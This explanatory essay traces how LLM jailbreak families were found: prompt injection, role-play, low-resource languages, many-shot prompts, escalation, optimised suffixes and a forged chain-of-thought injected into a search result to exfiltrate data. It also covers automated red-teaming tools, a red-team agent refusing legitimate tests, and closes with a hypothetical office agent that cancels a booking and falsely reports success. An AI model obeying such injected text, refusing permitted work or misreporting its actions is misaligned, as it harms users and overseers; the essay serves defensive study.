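People found some families by playing with a new model. In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator, ignoring its developer's instructions and following conflicting ones in the user's text. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison named the technique "prompt injection". Preamble, a security company, later said it had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022.

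Role-play followed within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December Reddit users were sharing prompts that told it to play a character without rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Role-play counts as a new attack family because it was another way to talk a model out of a rule. Goodside's examples went further because they exposed a new cause of failure. A language model reads its developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream and can't reliably tell them apart.

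Researchers found other families by predicting where a model would be weak and then testing the prediction. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Either the model's goals conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, or its safety training doesn't cover everything it can do. If the second reason is right, a model should refuse less often in a language that it understands but that was neglected in its safety training. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach at Brown University tested this on GPT-4 in October 2023 by translating harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. An attacker who could try several of these languages succeeded with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English.

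In April 2024, Anthropic reported that long inputs full of examples could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, and by then some could read the equivalent of a long novel at once. The team reasoned that a very long series of examples of an assistant giving harmful help might teach the model to do the same. The success rate rose with the number of examples, following much the same kind of curve as for harmless tasks.

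Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan at Microsoft described gradual escalation in the same month. The conversation starts harmlessly and escalates in small steps, and the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. They did this by hand before automating it. Others had probably done it earlier, since Anthropic's 2022 collection of human attacks consists of multi-turn conversations.

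### Families that came from software

In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues wrote an algorithm that builds a short string of words by swapping one word at a time, using the model's internals to estimate which swap will do most to produce a target output. Adding one such string to any input could ruin a model's performance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model's accuracy fell from about 90% to under 1% on the pairs where it did follow. The same method made GPT-2 produce racist text, but these strings were not yet jailbreaks because GPT-2 had no safety training.

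Andy Zou and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in July 2023, searching for strings that, when added to a harmful request, made the model comply. They built the strings on open models, and some also worked on commercial chatbots. Most look like random words and punctuation that a person would be unlikely to type by chance. This is the clearest case of a family that software found first, though people still decided in advance that the attack would be a short string, and the algorithm found its contents. Wallace and Nikhil Kandpal, another member of the 2019 team, later co-led the work on *GPT-Red*.

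Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens in early 2023 with the help of software. A token is the chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads as a unit. The software clustered tokens by how a model represents them internally, and strange strings turned up near the centres of the clusters. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models evaded the question, produced a different word or replied with insults. This was a new class of failure, but the software had only listed the tokens, and Rumbelow and Watkins were the ones who noticed they were odd and tested them. A glitch token is not strictly a jailbreak, because the model can fail without breaking any safety rule.

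Perez and colleagues' attacker may deserve some credit too. In early 2022, ten months before the Reddit prompts, it had converged on asking a chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. This thought experiment is closely related to fiction and role-play. But Plato used the same one in his story of a shepherd whose ring makes him invisible, and the attacker was trained on human text. The chatbot also had no safety training to get around, only a prompt telling it to behave.

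| Family | First well-known report | How it came about | Novelty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings built by an algorithm | Wallace and colleagues, 2019; Zou and colleagues, 2023, for jailbreaks | Automated search | Attack family |
| Conflicting instructions | Goodside, September 2022 | Playing with a model | Failure class |
| Role-play | Reddit users, December 2022 | Playing with a model | Attack family |
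| Glitch tokens | Rumbelow and Watkins, early 2023 | A tool listed them, people recognised them | Failure class |
| Languages with little online text | Yong and colleagues, October 2023 | Testing a hypothesis | Attack family |
| Long contexts full of examples | Anthropic, April 2024 | Testing a hypothesis | Attack family |
| Gradual escalation | Russinovich and colleagues, April 2024 | By hand, then with software | Attack family |
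| Fake chain of thought | Two teams, in dispute | Self-play and a hackathon | Attack family |

This table is weak evidence that machines can't find new families. Millions of people have experimented with chatbots since 2022, while only a few research teams have run automated searches, most of them with small attackers and short budgets. A family also gets a name only when somebody can describe it, so a search may already have produced one that nobody recognised and that was archived under the label of the nearest known tactic.

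The early families have also become much less effective. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that fixed templates, including role-play and disguised text, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against two recent Claude models, while attackers that adapted to the model's replies did much better.

### Searching among known tactics

Many automated attackers today could not add a row to the table, because they choose from tactics that people have already published. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* (2026) describes WildTeaming, which draws on about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from public sources. Combining one query with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions. Researchers at Capital One added a small learning system that estimates which combinations will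 succeed and tries those more often. Over 10,000 attempts, it more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate against three open models and found a wider range of successful queries, but it still used only tactics from the list.

AI agents that plan a whole test work in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026), an operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent selects attacks from a catalogue, alters their wording or format, runs them and has a language model judge the results. An agent from the security firm Dreadnode ran 674 attacks against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The agent saves the operator a lot of work but doesn't add new attacks to the catalogue. A co-author of the Dreadnode paper also reports that it sometimes refuses to assemble a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the goal as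 harmful.

Automated search is often strongest when people give it an attack to improve. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into a powerful one. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that people invented and asks for all the variations. Finding these variants is useful because a developer who blocks only the original attack will miss the rest.

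### The fake chain of thought

GPT-Red produced the strongest recent candidate for a new family. Late in its training, it began to place text that imitates the target's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) in material that the target reads. In OpenAI's main example, a doctored search result contains realistic content, imitation reasoning about a nonexistent company policy, and an instruction to send out simulated private data. The target referred to the imitation as if it were its own earlier thinking and followed the instruction. Chris Choquette-Choo of OpenAI compared the trick to telling somebody that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

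OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that its researchers had not seen this type of attack before. After the story came out, a second team, unconnected with OpenAI, told the magazine that they had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time, which they called chain-of-thought forgery. It was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find new weaknesses in its open model gpt-oss-20b.

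OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had discovered its version before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the hackathon. OpenAI then revised the paper, and a footnote now describes the attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery and credits Ye and colleagues (2026) with discovering it concurrently.

The two accounts are compatible because they compare different dates. OpenAI compares an internal date with the date of a public post, but the other team must have had the idea before writing about it. Outsiders can check the date of the post but not the internal date. A training log showing when GPT-Red first wrote such an attack would settle which came first. The table of origins uses the date of the first public report, so the hackathon team has the better case there.

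A third group may also have a claim. In February 2025, months before the hackathon, Martin Kuo and colleagues published *H-CoT*, which describes a jailbreak that puts imitation reasoning into a request to a reasoning model. This attack differs from the later versions because the text comes from the user, not from a web page or file that the model reads during a task. But the central trick is much the same, which makes it harder to regard either later version as the start of a family.

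Whether GPT-Red could have learned the idea from somebody else also matters more here than who had it first. The final version started from GPT-5.5, whose training text may have included papers and posts on jailbreaks. OpenAI had also been training earlier versions of the attacker for months, so the attack could have come from one of those. GPT-Red used it only late in training, but that is weak evidence that GPT-Red invented it, because the model could have learned the attack earlier and not used it while simple commands still worked.

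The fake chain of thought appears to be a new attack family but not a new failure class. Many different inputs can share the tactic, and OpenAI reports many variations on it. It works for the same reason as Goodside's 2022 examples, in which a model treated a stranger's text as if it came from someone with authority. The government testers found a related trick, a false note saying that a human had reviewed the content, which got attacks past Anthropic's early classifiers. GPT-Red's clever variation is a forged note that purports to come from the model itself.

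As far as its paper shows, nobody at OpenAI gave GPT-Red this tactic, which weakens the most sceptical view of automated search. But at least one team of people found a very similar attack at about the same time. This suggests the tactic was easy to find once models began to reason in text, and by then both people and machines were looking hard.

### Anvil and the 54 strategies

Anthropic has compared people and software strategy by strategy. In November 2026, it described Anvil, a system that uses Claude to look for weaknesses in the safeguards around Anthropic's own models. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on the announcement, Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each session adapts its requests to the target's replies over many attempts.

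The first test concerned safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic had paid outside testers to attack them in a bug bounty. In over seven weeks and 430 hours, the testers found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then ran Anvil on the same eight questions against three generations of its classifier, for 24 combinations. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of them and an equally severe one in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had reported the same result in October, along with the claim that it let Anthropic bring forward a goal set for January 2027.

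These scores measure severity and speed. To compare the kinds of attack, Anthropic sampled the records of both sides, and Claude described the method behind each attack and sorted the methods into 54 clusters.

| Who used the strategy | Clusters | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People therefore used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. Anvil's sample lacked 38% of the strategies people used, while the human sample lacked 17% of Anvil's. Anthropic concludes that Anvil reproduces most of what people do, often does it better, and finds some routes that people miss. The numbers are consistent with this, but people used a wider range of strategies.

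Anvil's six strategies scored higher, but the two medians describe different strategies, so they can't show how well people would have done with Anvil's six, or Anvil with the people's 18. Anvil may also have had better tools. Anthropic's previous automated attacker couldn't probe the safety classifier's scores, but Anvil apparently can. An attacker can use a score to see how close a failed request came to getting through, whereas an outsider usually learns only that it was blocked.

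Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing in a foreign language. Both resemble families that people reported first, as listed in the table of origins. Some of the 30 shared strategies may therefore be shared because researchers supplied them, and a count of what Anvil found by itself would need to exclude those.

The clusters also depend on Claude. Models from the same family wrote the attacks and decided which were alike, so the result depends on what those models treat as a distinct strategy. Suppose testers and a machine both use a bedtime story to attack the publisher's chatbot, but only the machine sets it on a submarine. Sorting by setting would count the machine's story as a strategy that people missed, while sorting by tactic would put both stories in the same cluster. A strategy missing from one side's sample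 may also exist elsewhere in its records. A fairer check would have people sort the attacks without knowing who wrote them, and then test whether the six hold up when the attacks are sorted into broader clusters.

Without descriptions of the six, the safest grade is somewhere between attack variant and attack family. They are very unlikely to be new failure classes, because success in this test always meant getting an answer to one of eight harmful questions past the classifier.

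Anvil's other tests also suggest that persistence accounts for much of its success. In simulated hacking tasks, it mainly divided tasks into parts that looked harmless and reworded or translated requests until something got through. More than 84% of the sessions contained at least five such attempts in a row. Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks, while Anthropic's previous system completed 75 with a similar budget. In a test of whether a model would reveal its private reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests and the human experts found theirs after about 102,200, but the worst leaks each side found were about equally serious. Dylan Hunn of OpenAI similarly describes GPT-Red as extremely persistent in working on an attack once it has found one.

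One result from the hacking tests suggests the opposite. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic checked the records and rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Its rule required the protected model to do every step, which is reasonable for measuring one model's safeguards. But a real attacker could use the experts' method, which Anvil's test did not count.

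Anvil's range also depends on the Claude model behind it. Stronger models broke through the safeguards more often. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

### Searching without human seeds

*AutoDAN-Turbo*, a 2024 paper by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, claims to discover jailbreak strategies without starting from human-written ones. An attacker model first tries to break the target without any suggested tactic, and a scoring model rates the replies. When one attempt scores higher than an earlier one, another model writes a short description of what changed and stores it as a strategy. Later attempts draw on the stored strategies. The paper reports an 88.5% success rate against a 2023 version of GPT-4.

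Even without seeds, the method draws on human knowledge, because the attacker, scorer and summariser are all language models trained on text about persuasion, fiction and very probably jailbreaks. When the summariser names what made an attack work, it will tend to use a name from its training data, which could hide a new tactic or make an old one look like a discovery. When Liu and colleagues added human-designed strategies, the success rate rose to 93.4%. The gain suggests that people still had something to contribute, although a larger library could also have helped just by offering more strategies to try.

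*AutoDAN-Turbo* shows that a system can assemble a set of working attack families without anybody listing them. Showing that any of those families was new would require comparing them with everything published before the attacker's training ended, and a high success rate is no substitute for that comparison.

*Claudini*, a 2026 study, had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write new algorithms for building strings like those of Zou and colleagues. The agent started from the code of earlier methods, which reportedly mattered greatly, then repeatedly tested and improved its changes. The resulting algorithms reportedly beat the human-designed ones. The search algorithms are new, but the attacks they produce belong to a family that dates from 2019, so they count as variants under the three grades.

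*Claudini* and Anvil both raise the question of how much credit a search deserves when it builds on known methods. If a search does well because it has 30 earlier methods to build on, it is working as human researchers do, just as Zou and colleagues built on Wallace and colleagues. A developer who only wants to find vulnerabilities quickly has good reason to supply every known tactic. But it is then hard to use the same run as evidence that the search would find a tactic nobody could supply.

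### Withholding a known family

Researchers could test this directly by hiding a known family from a search and seeing whether the search recovers it. The steps would be:

1. Choose a family and write down what counts as belonging to it before the search starts.
2. Confirm that the target is vulnerable, using attacks that people wrote. If they all fail, there is nothing to recover.
3. Remove the family from the seeds, the categories, the examples and the instructions to every model involved, and leave the other families in.
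4. Use an attacker model whose training data end before anybody published the family.
5. Run the search many times, with a neutral shadow beside it.
6. Mix the successful attacks with attacks from other sources, and have people label them without knowing where they came from.
7. For each attack labelled as a member of the family, take the tactic out and try again. Count a recovery only if the attack then fails.

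The last step matters because an attack can include a tactic that doesn't help it succeed. Damianakis and Psounis found that one attacker reached every class in their taxonomy largely by adding extra elements to a single basic trick.

| Search with the judge | Shadow without the judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the family | Does not | Feedback from the target led the search there |
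| Recovers the family | Recovers it too | The attacker model already tended to write such attacks |
| Does not | Recovers the family | The search narrowed onto something else that scored better |
| Does not | Does not | The family is out of reach, or the runs were too few |

A few failed runs are weak evidence that a search cannot recover a jailbreak family. If the search has a 10% chance of recovering the family in each run, ten runs will all miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A single family could also be unusually easy or hard to recover, so the researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure with several families.

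The design of some searches prevents them from finding certain jailbreak families. Rainbow Teaming sends the target one prompt at a time, so it can't find gradual escalation, which needs a conversation. An attacker that writes short prompts can't find jailbreaks that fill a long context with examples. A judge that looks for harmful content would reward glitch tokens only when the model happened to reply with an insult. Designers could identify these limits without an experiment by checking, for each known family, whether their search can express it and whether their judge would notice it.

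Step 4 is the hardest to satisfy. Asking the attacker model to list known tactics is a weak check, because it can use tactics it leaves out. An older model is a safer choice for this test but also less capable, so its failure might reflect limited skill rather than a limit of search in general. The fake chain of thought is a good candidate because its public history is short. Researchers could run an attacker trained only on data from before 2025 against defenders that reason in text and see whether the tactic appears again.

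Researchers could also avoid the problem by planting a weakness that nobody could have read about, much as Kim and colleagues planted mistakes in copies of a network. For example, they could train the publisher's chatbot to reveal an ending whenever a request is written as a recipe, then test whether a search discovers this. This rules out leakage, but planted weaknesses may be harder to find than natural ones. A natural weakness usually has a cause that also produces partial failures, which the search can follow towards a full one. A planted trigger may give no sign until the attacker finds the exact trigger.

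OpenAI ran nearly the reverse of this experiment when it kept some of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. Withholding a jailbreak family from the attacker would use much of the same setup.

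## What do unnatural optimised inputs reveal?

If the publisher's chatbot gives away an ending in a bedtime story, a developer can see that it did so because it was playing a character. If it gives away the ending because somebody added a string of random-looking words and punctuation, the developer can't see why the string worked. The string may have exposed a disposition, meaning something stable about how the model decides what to refuse. Or it may have worked by chance, because a model computes its reply with billions of multiplications and additions, and a search that tries enough inputs might find one that happens to change the result. A developer would want to retrain a model with a bad disposition, but might just filter out a string that worked by chance.

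### Pictures with the wrong labels

Researchers first had this argument about image classifiers. An adversarial example can look unchanged to a person and still make a classifier call a dog a cat. Many researchers blamed flaws in the network, which they thought better training would remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change features that people can't see but that are genuinely useful for telling dogs from cats.

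They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for a car and −1 for a face. Then a feature is

useful if the average of y × f(x) is above 0

robust if the average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) is also above 0

where δ is any small change the attacker may make to the picture. Suppose a feature for wheels is 1 for cars and −1 for faces, and small changes can shift it by at most 0.1. In the worst case, its average is still 0.9, so it is robust. A faint texture might average 0.3 for cars and −0.3 for faces, but small changes can shift it by 0.5. Its worst case is −0.2, so it is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so the network uses both features, and an attacker can flip the texture without anybody noticing.

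To test the idea, they altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a particular wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, a picture of a dog might now be labelled as a cat. In one version they picked the wrong labels at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as always labelling dogs as cats. For each version, they trained a new classifier on only the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

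| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a classifier that had learned from what people see in those pictures would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the alterations.

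This could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably pick up the same faint textures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures, and the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* illustrates the intuition with software, since several hastily written programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

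### The replies

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. The strongest objection was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. He then tested them on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment. The table shows his results on CIFAR-10 with the change to each pixel limited separately.

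| | Standard adversarial examples | Nakkiran's |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fool a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on them, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the same network, wrong labels by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Limiting the total size of the alteration instead gave much the same pattern. Nakkiran's adversarial examples are bugs in a single network. The only useful features in these pictures were the ones people see, so a network trained on them learned to call dogs cats, as a person would have.

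He also showed how such a bug can arise. He trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule would still be correct after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The trained network gave the wrong answer after changes of 0.01, because it had learned a distorted rule to fit the wrong labels. When he stopped training early, the network was robust.

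Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that they had never claimed adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that fixing the bugs won't remove all adversarial examples, because some come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's pictures neither fooled new networks nor taught them anything, which fits their finding that the two effects go together. Both points seem right, and they suggest a practical test. If an unnatural input also works on models trained separately, it probably exploits something the models learned from the world, and if it works on only one, it may be an accident.

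Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were responsible for this result. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and gave them its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be called an "8". A network trained only on the mislabelled clothes then recognised 91% of handwritten digits. He concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them.

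Engstrom and colleagues replied that the leaked information is the set of features the first network uses, which is their own hypothesis. For example, a network that partly recognises frogs by their green background will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the next network learns to associate green with frogs. They also pointed out that a network chose the labels in Nakkiran's experiment too, yet the new network didn't recover the original one. That answers the claim that labels alone explain everything, but Wallace's result still means that learning from mislabelled pictures is not, by itself, evidence about adversarial examples.

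*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raises a narrower concern. When the wrong labels are random, a small alteration can add a trace of an ordinary visible feature, such as a slightly more cat-like ear, and the new network may learn from that trace. The fixed rule guards against this because the visible features then point firmly to the wrong answer, so the 43.7% result is better evidence than the 63.3% result.

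People may also be able to perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. The paper says the features must be more than quirks of one training set, which is too strong given Nakkiran's results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

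### What the strings do inside a language model

The results on images don't settle the question for text. People can easily see a string of gibberish, and models learn to refuse requests late in training, on top of everything they learned from their data. Researchers have therefore studied what happens inside language models when such a string works.

A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these states over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of internal states. A version of this direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless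 ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They then took a string that made a small Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model three times: unchanged, followed by the string, and followed by random text of the same length. The refusal direction was strong both for the unchanged requests and for those with random text. The optimised string heavily suppressed it, and the model's state looked much as it did for harmless requests.

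They traced this to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction. An attention head is a component that picks which earlier parts of the text to draw information from. These heads normally draw on the request, where the harmful content is, but with the string present they drew mostly on the string.

This is good evidence that the string acts on the model's refusal mechanism, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one small model and one string. They also don't know what the direction represents, which might be "refuse", "harm" or "danger". An earlier study by Andy Zou and colleagues, which they cite, found that such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If both findings hold, the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

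*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that jailbreak strings divert the model's attention in the last few tokens before the reply begins, and that strings that work on more requests divert it more strongly. Damping this diversion weakened the attacks with little harm to the model's usefulness, so it seems to be a cause of their success. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that the pattern of attention depends on where in the input the odd text sits, and that some attacks succeed while most layers still attend mainly to the request, so diverted attention is only part of the explanation.

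The internal studies suggest a way to reconcile the two sides, which is that an accidental string can exploit a real weakness. A particular sequence of nonsense words has no inherent connection to "don't refuse", so it might well have had no effect on a model from another training run. But a model whose refusals depend on a single direction, computed just before it responds, has a real fault that many strings can probably exploit.

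A thousand optimised strings with no words in common would belong to one attack family if they all divert the model's attention from the request in the same way. A developer who fixes that mechanism would stop most of them.

### How far the strings travel

Zou and colleagues originally reported that strings built on open models also worked on commercial chatbots, which suggested that the models shared a weakness. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They built three strings on each of the model combinations that had worked best in the earlier work, and measured how much each string raised the share of harmful replies. They used Llama Guard to judge the replies, whereas the earlier work had looked for typical phrases in them.

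Some strings transferred to other models, but on average the strings had no effect on Llama 2-chat 7B, Gemma 7B or Starling 7B-beta. Strings built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even strings built on the larger model raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that this method doesn't reliably find widely transferable strings, not that no such strings exist. In a later study, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same method failed on both models tested.

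By the test from the image debate, many of these strings look like accidents. Readable attacks seem to transfer better between models. The prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues found kept about half their success rate on other models, but the two studies used different attacks and measures, so the comparison is rough.

The strings are also fragile. Meade and colleagues cite research in which changing a few characters made many attacks fail, and other research on filters that detect unnatural text. A bedtime story still makes sense with a typo, because its meaning doesn't depend on exact spelling.

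In the same experiments, however, the nonsense strings showed that some models' refusals were shallow, which ordinary tests had missed. The models that resisted the strings had all been trained on judgements about which of two replies is better, while others had learned safe behaviour only by imitating examples. The two groups can look alike on plain harmful requests: Llama 2-chat 7B gave no harmful replies, and a copy trained to imitate it gave them 0.2% of the time. But the strings were quicker to find for the imitators and worked on them more often, including on kinds of request that had not been used to build the strings.

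A model's resistance to optimised strings is weak evidence that it will resist role play. Rainbow Teaming also targeted Llama 2-chat 7B, and the prompts in its archive worked 92% of the time.

### Staying in ordinary language

The most common complaint about unnatural optimised inputs is that nobody would type them. Meade and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, such as Llama 2, the chance of producing a given string of that length at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) object to optimised prompts for this reason in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They instead search for categories of ordinary request, described in plain language, that lead a model to break its written rules of character.

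Others keep searching for single prompts but reward the attacker for natural wording, as Lee and colleagues did with the naturalness factor in their GFlowNet. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) includes terms for fluency and variety in the attacker's training objective. The designers describe the behaviour they want to find as a question and its answer, and a judge model reads the target's reply and estimates the probability of that answer.

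Natural-language search is difficult when the behaviour is very rare. If a target gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies, an attacker in training will almost never see it and so has almost nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed its propensity bound in 2025 to address this. The method samples replies from a separate model that shows the behaviour more readily and uses them to build a smoother reward, as the lab's Sarah Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*.

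*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the score for a prompt x and a reply y that the helper model has written:

score = λ × S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

S is the judge's score for how well the reply shows the behaviour, p is the target's probability of writing that reply, q is the helper's probability of writing it, and λ is a weight. The attacker's reward rises as the target becomes more likely to write the bad reply, even if the target has never written it.

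The average score is a lower bound on

log [average of exp(λ × S) over the target's own replies]

This holds because the average over the target's replies equals an average over the helper's, with each reply weighted by p/q, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Taking the logarithm of each weighted term gives the score above.

Suppose the helper always writes the same harmful reply, S is 1 for that reply and 0 for every other, and λ is 10.

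| Chance that the target writes the reply | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | Average score | Quantity it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 5.39 | 5.40 |

An attacker that improves its prompt from the first row to the second would probably see no difference in the sampled replies, but the score rises from 0.79 to 3.09.

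According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, the quantity reflects both how often and how strongly a model's replies meet the criteria. The formula combines the two, so with λ at 10, a prompt that always draws a reply scoring 0.5 has a value of 5, about the same as one that draws a reply scoring 1 once in 149 attempts and 0 otherwise. Because the quantity is only a lower bound, a low value doesn't show that the behaviour is rare. The helper may just have written replies the target would never write.

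Transluce used the bound to train attackers against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and reports that the attackers found previously unknown behaviours of concern. In the main example, the attacker's prompt simulates an anxious, depressed user who asks Qwen what to do, and the model encourages the user to self-harm. A person in that state could plausibly write such a message, which makes the finding more worrying than a reply to gibberish. Encouraging self-harm is a known type of failure, and the judge was given a description of the behaviour. The new finding was that these models did it in reply to a message with no trick in it. The lab followed up in July 2026 with *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues more than 1,300 behaviour patterns.

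### Existence and frequency

A single successful input, however odd, proves that a behaviour is possible. If a nonsense string gets a chatbot to explain something dangerous, the model can explain it, and its training has only stopped it from doing so in usual circumstances. The forum post *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes an auditing framework that uses GPT-3.5 to distinguish capability from propensity. A jailbreak shows that the model is capable of producing harmful content, while its usual polite refusal shows a propensity not to.

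How often a failure will happen depends on two quantities for every possible input:

expected failures = sum over all inputs of (times people send the input) × (chance that the model fails on it)

The numbers below are invented and refer to a million conversations with the publisher's chatbot.

| Input | Times sent | Chance of revealing an ending | Endings revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense string | 0 | 95% | 0 |
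| A bedtime story | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| An ordinary question about the plot | 300,000 | 0.1% | 300 |

A search that ranks inputs by success rate would put the string first and might never report the ordinary question, which does the most damage. The propensity bound only partly fixes this, because it concerns the chance that the model fails on a given prompt. Natural wording rules out prompts that people would practically never send, but it doesn't measure how often they send the others. Transluce's "propensity" therefore differs slightly from the everyday sense of what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to provoke it. *PropensityBench* uses the word for what a model would do if it had dangerous capabilities, and tests this with simulated tools.

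To estimate how often a behaviour will occur, researchers have to say which inputs they expect. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a model's risk relative to a stated distribution of prompts and tracks each prompt's probability while searching for severe behaviour. It found some risk in every model it tested, but a different distribution could give different figures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may also behave safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.

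How often people send an input can also change overnight. If somebody posts the nonsense string on a forum and 500 readers try it, the model reveals 475 endings, and the string becomes the worst input of the three. Attackers choose their inputs, so a string's improbability protects a model only until the string is public. For failures that need an attacker, such as help with a crime, finding one working input is already serious. For failures that harm an unsuspecting user, such as the advice to the depressed user, a developer needs to know how often people write messages like that, which optimising the prompt doesn't measure.

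## Can the same search find misaligned behaviour?

Suppose the publisher also uses its chatbot's model as an office agent that books meeting rooms, orders paper and sends the staff a weekly summary of its work. A manager wants a room for Thursday, but none is free. The agent cancels the chess club's booking and writes in its summary that a room was available. Nobody tricked the agent, and a judge that read only the summary would find nothing wrong.

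Researchers call behaviour like this misaligned, and they worry most about deception, sabotage and attempts to gain power or avoid being shut down.

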